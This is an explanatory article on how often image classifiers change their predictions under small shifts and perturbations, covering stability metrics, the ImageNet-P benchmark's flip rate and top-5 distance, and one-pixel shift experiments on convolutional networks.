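# How often image classifiers change their predictions under small shifts, gradual perturbations and adjacent video frames

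## What a prediction flip is and how it differs from an error

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label on a fixed list and return the label with the highest score. A prediction flip is a change in the returned label between two versions of an image that should receive the same label, such as a photograph and a copy moved by one pixel, or two neighbouring frames of a video. People usually see no difference between the two versions.

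*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) describes such a case. Azulay and Weiss placed a photograph of a Kuvasz, a breed of large white dog, inside a larger canvas, filled in the surroundings and slid the dog vertically. Their network, InceptionResNet-V2, labels about 80% of test photographs correctly. Yet its score for "Kuvasz" dropped abruptly between positions that look the same to a person, and a shift of one pixel could change the prediction.

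The photograph came from ImageNet, the dataset used in most research on flips. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories, many as narrow as a single dog breed. A network's top-1 prediction is its highest-scoring label, and its top-5 predictions are the five highest-scoring labels in order. Only a change in the top-1 prediction counts as a flip.

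Both versions of the image have the same true label, so a flip means at least one of the two predictions is wrong. But a network can also make errors without a flip, as when it labels the Kuvasz a polar bear in both versions.

Some flips are near-ties, where two labels have almost equal scores and a tiny pixel change swaps their order. Others are large swings in the scores. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cut 32 slightly different views from one photograph of a golf ball and ran them through DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a huge image collection. The probability of "golf ball" changed drastically between views a few pixels apart. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found the same with a vision-language model, which answers written questions about a picture. Asked whether an image contained two monarch butterflies,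 the model changed its answer from "yes" to "no" after a two-pixel shift, and its probabilities moved much further than a small step across 50%.

Whether a prediction should stay the same depends on the question and on how the image changes. Tilting a picture should not change the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?", but it may well change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?". A shift can also push the object out of the frame, so Shifman and Weiss tested only photographs in which the object stayed fully visible in every view.

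### Shifts and convolutional networks

Much of the research on flips concerns convolutional networks, a type of neural network dating from the 1980s that its designers expected to cope with shifts. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. The resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map, is the next layer's input. If the picture moves three pixels to the right, the pattern in the feature map also moves three positions to the right, a property called shift equivariance. Shift invariance is stricter and requires the output to stay exactly the same when the picture moves. A network can get from equivariance to invariance by averaging each feature map over all positions at the end, because moving a pattern does not change its average.

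Most networks also downsample, which breaks shift equivariance. They keep only every s-th value of a feature map, where s is the stride, to save memory and let later filters cover a larger part of the picture. After a one-pixel shift, different values land on the positions that the network keeps.

Researchers shift images in two ways, and the results are not interchangeable. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. In a crop shift, the researcher moves a window over a larger picture. The usual ImageNet procedure resizes a photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and takes a 224 × 224 window from it. Moving the window one pixel to the right removes the leftmost column and adds 224 new pixels on the right, less than half a percent of the window's 50,176. The effect resembles a camera turning very slightly.

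Cyclic shifts make for a cleaner experiment than crop shifts because no information enters or leaves the image, so any flip must come from the network itself. For this reason, Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, used them for tests on small images, though he used crop shifts on ImageNet to stay close to normal practice. Crop shifts add a second source of flips because they change the image at its border. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, explained that these small differences grow and spread from layer to layer, until even a network without any downsampling loses its invariance. A network guaranteed to be invariant to cyclic shifts can therefore still change its prediction when the camera moves. Shifman and Weiss tested a network with this guarantee, and one-pixel crop shifts still changed some of its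 predictions.

### Corruption accuracy and stability

The usual formal definitions come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced one benchmark for errors on degraded images, ImageNet-C, and another for flips, ImageNet-P. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its true label. Let c be a corruption such as noise, blur, snow or heavy compression, and let ε be a perturbation, a change so slight that it barely shows. Then

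- corruption accuracy is P(f(c(x)) = y), the probability that the label of the corrupted image is correct;
- stability is P(f(ε(x)) = f(x)), the probability that the label of the perturbed image equals the label of the original.

The error rate and the flip probability are both averages over the images and the corruptions or perturbations in the test. Stability, which many papers call "consistency", is one minus the flip probability.

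The formula for stability does not include the true label y, so flips can be measured on unlabelled images. For the same reason, repeating a mistake counts as a success and correcting one counts as a failure. Accuracy, as Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, goes up whenever a perturbation happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one, even though the model has changed its decision. They also warned that high consistency may only mean that the perturbations were too weak to affect the model.

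Papers also differ in which two images they compare. Shifman and Weiss compared a shifted image with the original, Zhang compared two randomly shifted copies with each other, and most ImageNet-P tests compare each frame of a sequence with the previous frame. For this reason alone, flip probabilities from different papers are seldom comparable.

### How far accuracy limits flips

Accuracy and stability have separate formulas, but each limits the values the other can take. Suppose a classifier has error rate e on a set of images and e′ on altered copies of them. Let a be the share of images it gets right only in the original version, b the share it gets right only in the altered version, and w the share it gets wrong in both. Then e = b + w and e′ = a + w.

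Every image in the shares a and b is a flip, since a right label and a wrong label cannot be the same. An image in w is a flip only if the two wrong labels differ. The flip probability therefore lies somewhere between a + b and a + b + w. The lower end, a + b, is at least |a − b|, which equals |e − e′|. The upper end equals e + e′ − w, which is at most e + e′. So

|e − e′| ≤ flip probability ≤ e + e′,

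with a ceiling of 100% where the sum exceeds that.

The lower bound is useful when an alteration greatly increases the error rate. If fog raises the error rate from 24% to 60%, at least 36% of the predictions have changed. A one-pixel shift barely changes the error rate, so the lower bound is close to zero. The upper bound is tight only when a classifier is very accurate. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has an error rate of about 24% on ImageNet. If its error rate were the same on both versions of the images, it could flip on anywhere from 0% to 48% of them. At an error rate of 2%, the range would be 0% to 4%.

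Within the range, accuracy settles nothing. Take 1,000 images, a shifted copy of each, and two classifiers that are both right on 800 of the originals and on 800 of the copies:

| Original | Shifted copy | Flip? | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | 800 | 600 |
| right | wrong | yes | 0 | 200 |
| wrong | right | yes | 0 | 200 |
| wrong | wrong, same label | no | 200 | 0 |
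| wrong | wrong, different label | yes | 0 | 0 |

Classifier A never flips, while classifier B flips on 400 images, or 40%, the most its error rates allow. Yet the two classifiers are equally accurate on the originals and equally accurate on the copies.

Real networks can differ in the same way. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compared versions of XCiT-Nano, a small image transformer (a network that uses attention to relate the patches of an image to one another). Under random cyclic shifts, the ordinary version had an accuracy of 70.4% and a consistency of 83.7%, so its flip probability was 16.3%. A version with a modified architecture had an accuracy of 70.5% and a consistency of 99.2%, so its flip probability was 0.8%. A third version never flipped under whole-pixel shifts but was the least accurate, at 68.4%.

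A low flip probability can only be interpreted alongside the classifier's accuracy. A perfect classifier never flips, but neither does one that returns "golf ball" for every picture, which is right 0.1% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 equally large validation categories. Another classifier might scramble the pixel values into an effectively random label, so that the slightest change to the picture gives a new random label. It is also right 0.1% of the time, but it flips on 99.9% of image pairs.

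Stable errors are also common in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under a range of mild visual changes. When its answer stayed the same under all of them, it was correct 88% of the time, compared with 79% overall. About one in eight of the stable answers was therefore wrong.

### Average and worst case

Flip probability is an average over images and variants, but a user may care more about whether any variant can change the prediction. Worst-case consistency is the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every variant in a given set. Shifman and Weiss call it adversarial robustness because it describes an opponent who can choose the shift but can't otherwise change the image.

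The share of images whose prediction flips at least once can be much higher than the flip probability for a single variant. Suppose that each image has 20 variants and that each variant has a 1% chance of causing a flip, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 20 causes a flip is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the prediction flips at least once for about 18% of images.

Real flips are not independent, though assuming they are simplifies the calculation. If an average of 1% of predictions flip across 20 variants, the share of images that flip at least once could be as low as 1%, if the same images flip under every variant, or as high as 20%, if no image flips twice. Measured shares tend towards the low end of such ranges. In a test of GPT-4o, Rosenfeld and colleagues applied eight cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels to each image, and on average 8% of the answers changed. If the changes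 were independent, about 49% of the images would have had at least one changed answer, but only 19% did.

Flips are concentrated in certain images. Azulay and Weiss found that the chance of a flip after a one-pixel crop shift was close to zero for photographs that resembled the training images and approached 30% for those that did not. Different models also flip on some of the same inputs. When Jung and colleagues slightly adjusted the exposure, GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much weaker model, also changed its answer on 31 of them.

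Worst-case figures depend heavily on how many variants the tester allows, so they mean very little without the set of variants used. When Shifman and Weiss raised the maximum crop shift from one pixel to nine, ResNet-50's average consistency fell from 94.5% to 91.6%, and its worst-case consistency fell from 86.5% to 69.8%.

### Three senses of "separate"

Stability may be a separate property, or it may follow from accuracy, particularly accuracy on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from their benchmarks that stability and robustness to corruption "track distinct concepts", which could mean several things.

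Within the bounds above, prediction flips and errors are separate by definition, so no experiment could overturn the distinction. The table and the constant classifier are enough to show it.

Flip rate and error rate have different formulas, but whether they vary independently across real models is an empirical question. If they rise and fall together, measuring one makes measuring the other almost unnecessary. Jung and colleagues' results are mixed. Flips became rarer as accuracy rose across their four models, but the two best models had similar accuracy and very different flip rates. GPT-5.5 was 93.2% accurate and flipped at least once in 15 exposure changes on 9.6% of questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 was 91.8% accurate and did so on 21.7%. Four models are too few to establish either a general trend or an exception to it.

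For single predictions, too, flips may add no information beyond the network's own confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested this on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. It measured how well each signal ranked right predictions above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Consistency scored 0.737 and confidence 0.815, and adding further stability measures to a model that already used confidence brought no gain.

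Finally, errors and flips may share some causes but not others. A photograph unlike anything in the training set is likely to cause both, while downsampling could cause flips without reducing accuracy much. Researchers can test this by changing one part of a network and measuring the effect on its flips, its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on corrupted ones. If flips can fall substantially while both accuracies stay the same, stability has causes of its own, even if it is closely correlated with accuracy across ordinary models.

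## Synthetic perturbation sequences: the ImageNet-P benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to measure how often predictions flip when an image changes slightly in a way not designed to fool the classifier. They were concerned that erratic predictions undermine users' trust. They made ten sequences from each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, one for each type of perturbation. Each sequence has more than 30 frames. In the translation sequence, for example, the photograph slides from right to left by one pixel per frame.

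The translation, rotation, scaling and tilt perturbations change the picture's geometry, and tilt imitates a small change of viewpoint. Motion blur and zoom blur imitate a moving camera, while snow and brightness imitate weather and daylight. The remaining two perturbations add noise. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, and shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete particles.

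In eight of the ten sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the frame before it, so the changes add up. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, the steps are small enough that repeating them doesn't take the picture far from an ordinary photograph. In the two noise sequences, the first frame is the clean photograph, and every later frame is that photograph with its own faint layer of noise. The noise therefore doesn't accumulate, and frame 20 is no more closely related to frame 19 than to frame 5.

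ImageNet-P applies ten perturbations to 50,000 photographs, with 31 frames per sequence, for a total of 15.5 million frames. This is about four times as many images as ImageNet-C and 310 times as many as the ordinary validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich stopped at ten perturbations because of the dataset's size. They also made versions with smaller images, such as CIFAR-10-P. Researchers can use four additional perturbations (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and shear) to tune a method without using the test sequences.

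The protocol discourages training on the test perturbations, and researchers who do so are supposed to disclose it. It allows the usual training on random crops, although cropping overlaps with translation. Most networks have therefore seen shifted images throughout their training, yet their predictions still change within the translation sequences.

### Flip probability and mean flip rate

Suppose that a perturbation p gives m sequences of n frames each, and write x(i, j) for frame j of sequence i. The flip probability of a classifier f is

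FP(p) = 1 / (m(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j − 1)) ],

where i runs from 1 to m and j from 2 to n. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so the formula counts the flips between neighbouring frames and divides by the number of neighbouring pairs. For the noise sequences, x(i, 1) takes the place of x(i, j − 1), which means that every noisy frame is up against the clean photograph.

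Some perturbations cause far more flips than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's flip probability for each perturbation by AlexNet's for the same perturbation. AlexNet is an influential convolutional network from 2012 with an ImageNet error rate of 43.5%. This ratio is the flip rate, and the average of the ten flip rates is the mean flip rate, or mFR. AlexNet's mFR is 100% by definition, and a higher score is worse. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has an mFR of 112.6%.

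The table below gives AlexNet's reference values and ResNet-50's flip rates. The last column is the product of the two, ResNet-50's flip probabilities.

| Perturbation | AlexNet, flip probability | ResNet-50, flip rate | ResNet-50, flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65% | 59% | 14.0% |
| Shot noise | 30.06% | 58% | 17.4% |
| Motion blur | 9.30% | 64% | 6.0% |
| Zoom blur | 5.94% | 72% | 4.3% |
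| Snow | 11.93% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Brightness | 4.89% | 62% | 3.0% |
| Translation | 11.01% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.10% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Tilt | 7.05% | 57% | 4.0% |
| Scaling | 23.53% | 48% | 11.3% |

For translation, ResNet-50's flip rate of 44% is measured relative to AlexNet's rate of 11.01%, so its predicted label changes on about 4.8% of one-pixel steps. That is roughly 1.5 changes on average as an image shifts by 30 pixels. Scaling causes more flips. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, flips on 15.6% of scaling steps, or nearly five times in 30 steps.

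These are averages over all the photographs. Since flips tend to cluster in certain images, some sequences probably have several and others none.

Dividing by AlexNet's values also determines how much each perturbation counts. Lowering a network's flip probability under brightness changes by one percentage point lowers its mean flip rate by 2.0 points, because AlexNet's value is only 4.89%. The same improvement under shot noise lowers the mean flip rate by 0.3 points. Brightness counts about six times as much as shot noise only because AlexNet's predictions flipped less often under it. A method that helps with brightness will therefore score better than one that prevents just as many flips under shot noise.

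The average can also hide how a model performs on a particular perturbation. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, has a higher mean flip rate than ResNet-50 (66.9% against 58.0%), but its flip rate under translation is slightly lower (41% of AlexNet's, against 44% for ResNet-50). The translation score is therefore a better measure of stability under shifts than the mean.

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a companion score, the relative mCE, which first subtracts the error rate on clean images and so measures only the increase in error caused by corruption. They defined no relative flip rate for ImageNet-P because they found no natural way to formulate one. The clean counterpart of a flip probability is the chance that the prediction changes between a photograph and an identical copy. That chance is zero for any network that always gives the same output for the same input,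 so subtracting it would change nothing.

They also decided against using the probabilities that networks attach to their labels, because networks differ in calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities match how often they are right. One network may be right on 90% of the pictures to which it gives a probability of 90%, and another on only 70% of them. A score based on probabilities would partly measure this difference. Without probabilities, however, the flip count misses large changes that leave the top label the same, such as a fall in the probability of "golf ball" from 95% to 55%. It also counts a small change between two nearly tied labels the same as a large swing, as long as both change the top label.

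### Top-5 distance

Many applications show the user several candidate labels, and the order of the list can change even if the top label doesn't. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second measure, the top-5 distance.

To compute it for two frames, rank all 1,000 classes on each frame from likeliest to least likely. Let σ(i) be the rank on the second frame of the class that was in place i on the first. If the likeliest class drops to third, for instance, σ(1) = 3. The distance between the two rankings is

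d = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ 1 ≤ j − 1 ≤ 5 ],

where i runs from 1 to 5 and j runs from min(i, σ(i)) + 1 to max(i, σ(i)).

The inner sum counts the places a class has moved, up or down, and stops counting once the class has reached sixth place. The whole formula therefore reduces to

d = Σᵢ | i − min(σ(i), 6) |, with i from 1 to 5.

The paper's own examples, restated in words, show how the costs add up:

| Change between the two frames | Distance |
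|---|---|
| No change in the top five | 0 |
| First and second swap places | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| First drops to third; second and third move up | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Fifth drops to sixth | 1 |
| The last of the 1,000 classes jumps to first and pushes the others down | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| The top five reverse their order | 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 12 |

Once a class drops out of the top five, falling further adds no penalty. A drop from fifth place to sixth or to five-hundredth carries the same penalty of 1. The reasoning is that a user who sees only five labels can't tell the difference.

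The formula tracks only the classes in the first frame's top five, so a class that enters the top five in the second frame adds nothing to the total through its own move. As a result, the distance depends on which frame comes first. In the second-last row of the table, the total is 5. With the same two frames in the opposite order, the top class falls to last place and the other four each move up one place, so the total is 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9.

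The top-5 distance also gives every place on the list the same weight. Swapping fourth and fifth adds 2 to the distance, as much as swapping first and second, although most users would care much more about the top of the list. Hendrycks and Dietterich sketched an alternative for researchers who want to compare complete rankings, in which place i has a weight of 1/i. Swapping first and second then adds 0.75, while swapping fourth and fifth adds 0.0225, about 33 times less. They did not adopt this alternative for the benchmark.

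As with flips, the benchmark averages d over all pairs of neighbouring frames (or, for noise, over all comparisons with the clean frame) and divides by AlexNet's average for the same perturbation. The mean of these ratios over the ten perturbations is the mean top-5 distance, or mT5D. AlexNet's averages range from 1.19 for brightness to 5.76 for shot noise. For scaling, the average is 4.48 for AlexNet and 3.6 for ResNet-18, so a typical scaling step changes ResNet-18's top-5 list almost as much as moving the top class down to third would.

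The lower-ranked predictions change much more often than the top one. Under translation, ResNet-50's top-5 distance is 64% of AlexNet's 2.63, or about 1.7 per one-pixel step. That is close to the distance that one swap per step would produce, even though the top label changes on fewer than one step in twenty. This is probably because, when a network assigns most of the probability to one class, little is left for the others, so tiny differences determine their order.

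Mean flip rate and mean top-5 distance can give different answers about which network is more stable. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, lowered VGG-19's mean flip rate from 66.9% to 65.1% but raised its mean top-5 distance from 78.6% to 80.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations. This is true by top-5 distance, but the network became slightly more robust by flip rate, the measure most later papers quote. The two differences are small and point in opposite directions, so batch normalisation probably made little difference to VGG-19's stability.

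### Drift, flicker and step size

Comparing only neighbouring frames can give a misleading picture of a whole sequence. For example, two networks might classify the same 31 frames of a golf ball. Network A predicts "golf ball" for the first 15 frames and "ping-pong ball" for the other 16, so its prediction flips once in 30 comparisons, or 3.3% of the time. Network B predicts "golf ball" in every frame except frame 16, where it predicts "ping-pong ball", so its prediction flips twice, or 6.7% of the time. Measured by flip probability, network B is twice as unstable, even though it misclassifies only one frame.

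Comparing every frame with the first one instead reverses the order. Network A's label differs in 16 of 30 comparisons (53%) and network B's in only one (3.3%). Which network is worse depends on the use. Network B's flicker would annoy someone watching a live caption, while network A is more likely to give different labels to two photographs taken a few seconds apart. The ImageNet-P score measures flicker for eight of its perturbations. For the two kinds of noise, it measures how often the label differs from the one given to the clean image. The mean flip rate averages the two quantities.

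Some newer work avoids the problem by comparing every altered picture with the original. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tested vision-language models on shifted, padded, scaled and rotated pictures, used two such measures. One is the flip probability between each altered picture and its original. The other is the share of pictures with at least one flip, which equals one minus the worst-case consistency. Neither depends on the order of the variants, so neither can separate flicker from drift, but a label that changes and stays changed counts at every variant where it differs from the original.

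Flip probability also depends on the size of the step, so the same network would score differently on a sequence that moved two pixels per frame. There is no natural unit for comparing degrees of rotation with pixels of translation. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected that later networks might need a harder test, so they offered a version that compares each frame with the one two frames ahead. For the noise sequences, where frame order is meaningless, they supplied stronger noise.

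Comparing both neighbouring frames and frames two apart would also help to tell drift from flicker, although the second comparison was proposed only to make the test harder. A lasting change of label causes one flip between neighbouring frames but two between frames two apart, because two such pairs straddle the change. A single-frame blip causes two flips in either comparison. A label that alternates on every frame causes a flip at every step in the first comparison and none in the second. The ratio of the second count to the first would be about 2 for a network that drifts, about 1 for one with isolated blips, and close to 0 for one that keeps switching back and forth.

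Giving every perturbation the same effect on the pixels would not make the steps equally hard for a classifier. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* measured pixel change and prediction flips on CIFAR-10. JPEG compression changed the images about half as much as a brightness shift did (9.3 against 19.1 on the paper's scale), yet it flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness. The order of difficulty also varied by dataset. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, noise and blur caused the most flips, at 21.9% and 14.9%.

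Dividing a network's flip probability by AlexNet's partly corrects for the arbitrary step size of each perturbation, since larger steps raise the flip probability of both networks. But the resulting flip rate depends on the choice of reference network, which is also arbitrary. ResNet-50's flip rates range from 44% for translation to 72% for zoom blur, and one can't tell from these rates alone whether ResNet-50 is unusually weak on zoom blur or AlexNet is unusually good at it.

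### Missing labels and artificial changes

Flip counts ignore the true labels, so the same score can reflect harmless or damaging changes. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) shows this outside image classification, in models that read an instruction and locate the matching spot on a screenshot. Changing the screen's visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%) between right and wrong. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. A second kind of perturbation flipped a similar number of predictions, 726 (15.5%), but did lower accuracy.

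Stability can also improve as accuracy gets worse. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a pair of networks on CIFAR-10-P. A small network labels each picture first and passes it on to a larger one if its confidence is below 70%. Under the perturbation sequences, the pair's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. Its flips also became rarer, by 9% under noise and 67% under snow, fog and brightness changes. The small network's confidence fell below 70% less often, so it passed on 34% to 39% of the pictures, down from about half.

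The drop in accuracy is clear, but the evidence for a drop in flips is weaker. Mitra and colleagues defined their measure as changes in the pair's final label, but described it in their results as changes in the decision to pass a picture on. The baseline for the reductions is also unclear, since a sequence of identical clean frames has no flips to reduce. The mechanism is still plausible, because switching between two networks can itself cause flips, and those flips end if the system stops using the better network.

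A simple remedy is to report accuracy on the same frames, or to measure how often the prediction stays correct in sequences whose first frame the network classifies correctly. Neither would require new images, because the validation images are all labeled.

Another limit is that a computer program made all the changes. Each sequence varies one thing at a time, whereas with a hand-held camera the position, focus and lighting all change together, and the object may turn around. Tilting a flat photograph can't reveal the side of a dog that the camera never saw. According to the project page, which ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces, the sequences are MP4 video files. That format normally discards some detail, so neighbouring frames could differ by compression traces as well as by the intended one-pixel shift.

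With artificial changes, researchers don't have to check whether the object is still in view or whether the label still applies, which is laborious with real video. Since only one factor varies, they can also tell whether a network has trouble with rotation or with blur. ImageNet-P is better for finding which small changes cause flips than for estimating how often a network's predictions will flip in use.

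### Use since 2019

The scores from the original paper are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a mean flip rate of 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for the larger ResNeXt-101. By that December, *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) had reported 27.8% for a still larger ResNeXt, trained on about a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet. If its flips were distributed across the perturbations as AlexNet's were, its flip probability would be about 4%, compared with 14% for AlexNet. Its mean top-5 distance was 52.9%, so the stability of its top-five ordering had improved much less than that of its top label.

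ImageNet-P never attracted as many entries as its companion benchmark, ImageNet-C. The project page's leaderboard, last updated in August 2022, lists three results for ImageNet-P and ten for ImageNet-C, all with ResNet-50. The ImageNet-P results are 58.0% for the ordinary network, 51.2% for a version that blurs its feature maps before downsampling, and 37.4% for one trained with AugMix. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a training picture and penalises the network for giving the blends different predictions. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) built on AugMix in *NoisyMix* and still tested on ImageNet-P.

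Full ImageNet-P results have since become hard to find. Researchers in 2026 have used the small-image editions instead, and not always to count flips. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of three small convolutional networks and asked which properties of a network predict its performance on altered pictures. They used CIFAR-10-P, but mainly tried to predict the loss of accuracy on its frames. Stability scores also still appear when new methods adopt older test protocols for comparison. *S²-FracMix* (2026), for example, followed the protocol of the earlier training method PixMix and reported a consistency error of 4.8 against PixMix's 5.7.

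Other recent papers use their own alterations and do not divide by AlexNet's flip probability. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), which studied ways to reduce the computation that image transformers need, reported a "prediction flip rate" of 4.7% under rotation for ViT-Base, a standard transformer. This is a flip probability in the terms used here, so it is not comparable with ResNet-50's ImageNet-P flip rate of 52% for rotation. ResNet-50's flip probability of 6.8% is a closer match, but the comparison is still loose because the two tests rotate the pictures differently. Comparisons within the paper are more informative. ViT-Base's flip probability rose from 4.7% to 45.3% in the most heavily reduced version of the network.

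Some studies of small perturbations no longer count flips. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) examined large pre-trained networks that other programs build on. It measured how far a perturbation moves a network's internal representation of a picture, and how accurately a classifier built on that representation labels the perturbed picture. Measuring this movement suits networks that produce no labels of their own, but even a small movement can cross the boundary between two labels, so the distance can't substitute for a flip probability.

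The amount of computation required probably contributed to the decline, since a full run means classifying more than 15 million frames. Age is a less convincing explanation than it is for ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argued that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to current networks, because the huge sets of web images used to train them already contain blur and compression. A flip test depends much less on novelty, as the sliding photographs showed in 2019 with networks that had trained on shifted crops. The protocol's disclosure rule has held up less well, because researchers who train on billions of web images can hardly say which perturbations those images contain.

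## Controlled tests with one-pixel shifts

ImageNet-P's translation sequences shift images in only one way, so they can't show how much the flip probability depends on the shifting method, or why networks trained on shifted crops still change their predictions. Azulay and Weiss examined both questions using six pre-trained convolutional networks and 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

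Three of the networks came ready-trained from the software package Keras (VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNet-V2) and three from another package, PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121). VGG16 and ResNet-50 appear twice, with the same architecture but separately trained weights.

### Four kinds of one-pixel change

Most photographs are larger than the 224 × 224 pixels that these networks typically expect, so a tester has to either cut out part of the photograph or shrink it. Azulay and Weiss did both, in four tests:

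- In the crop test, they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to fit the network and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. The sizes and positions of the squares followed a distribution commonly used in training.
- In the black-border test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels long, placed it at a random position on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel.
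- In the filled-border test, they did the same but filled the canvas with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph.
- In the rescaling test, the photograph stayed in place on the black canvas and grew by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels.

Unlike a crop, a photograph on a canvas keeps all its content in both versions, but it looks unlike most training images.

Azulay and Weiss measured the mean absolute change as well as the flip probability. The mean absolute change is the average size of the change in the probability of the label that ranked first before the shift. If near-ties caused all the flips, it could be close to zero. But it is averaged over all 1,000 photographs, so it doesn't show how much the probability changed in those that flipped.

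| Network | Flip probability, crop | Flip probability, black border | Mean absolute change, crop | Mean absolute change, black border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 4.0 points | 8.6 points |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 4.5 points | 7.9 points |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
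| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 5.8 points | 9.3 points |

The black border roughly doubled or tripled the flip probability of every network in the table. Every photograph in a test underwent the same kind of one-pixel change, rather than one chosen to fool the networks.

The two copies of ResNet-50 differ more from each other than the three PyTorch networks do. The Keras copy flipped on 14% of crops and the PyTorch copy on 6.1%. With 1,000 photographs, this gap is too large to be chance, but the gaps between the PyTorch networks under the crop test could be. Architecture and accuracy can't explain the difference, because both copies are ResNet-50 and have an accuracy of about 76%. Differences in training or in the software that resizes the images are more likely causes.

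VGG16 changed its prediction about as often as ResNet-50 in PyTorch and far less often in Keras, although its design should make it more sensitive to shifts. Its last layers have separate weights for every position in the feature map, whereas ResNet-50 averages over all positions before classifying the image.

### Typical photographs and the limits of augmentation

Image classifiers are usually trained on random crops, a form of data augmentation, or adding altered copies of images to the training data. One would expect this to teach a network to ignore small shifts.

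Azulay and Weiss proposed that training on shifted images teaches a network to ignore shifts only in images like those in the training set. They distinguished full invariance, where shifting any pattern leaves the output unchanged, from partial invariance, where this holds only for familiar patterns. Training rewards a network only for labelling shifted training photographs correctly, so a network with partial invariance can do perfectly well in training.

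ImageNet's photographs are also less varied than their number suggests, because photographers tend to frame a subject in the same few ways. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in photographs of Tibetan terriers by hand and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. They also found strong biases in the position and size of objects in ImageNet's other categories. A network could therefore learn to tolerate shifts of large, centred terriers but still change its prediction when a small terrier near the edge of the picture shifts.

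To test the idea, they measured how typical each photograph was. They took the internal representation that ResNet-50 computes just before it assigns a label, and correlated it with those of all the training images. They defined typicality as the average correlation with the ten most similar training images. Flips under the crop test became steadily more common as typicality fell. The three networks they plotted had similar curves, although the typicality scores all came from ResNet-50.

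Unusual photographs are also harder to classify, so difficulty could cause both low typicality and flips. Azulay and Weiss partly checked this by using one network's confidence to predict flips in the others. Confidence predicted flips, but apparently less well than typicality did. This suggests typicality is more than a proxy for difficulty, though the comparison is informal.

In a second experiment, Azulay and Weiss placed the same kind of photographs on the canvas at different sizes. When the photograph was about 220 pixels across and nearly filled the canvas, a one-pixel change flipped the prediction about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the figure was about 30% for the more modern networks. This fits the explanation, since small pictures on a canvas are unfamiliar, but shrinking a photograph also removes detail and makes one pixel a larger share of its width (1% at 100 pixels,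 less than 0.5% at 220).

The third experiment avoids these problems because it varies the training and keeps the test the same. Azulay and Weiss trained versions of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without augmentation, with pictures randomly shrunk and moved around on a black background, and with pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation reduced flips mainly for the range of changes used in training. For example, a network trained on shrunken pictures did not become generally stable under shifts.

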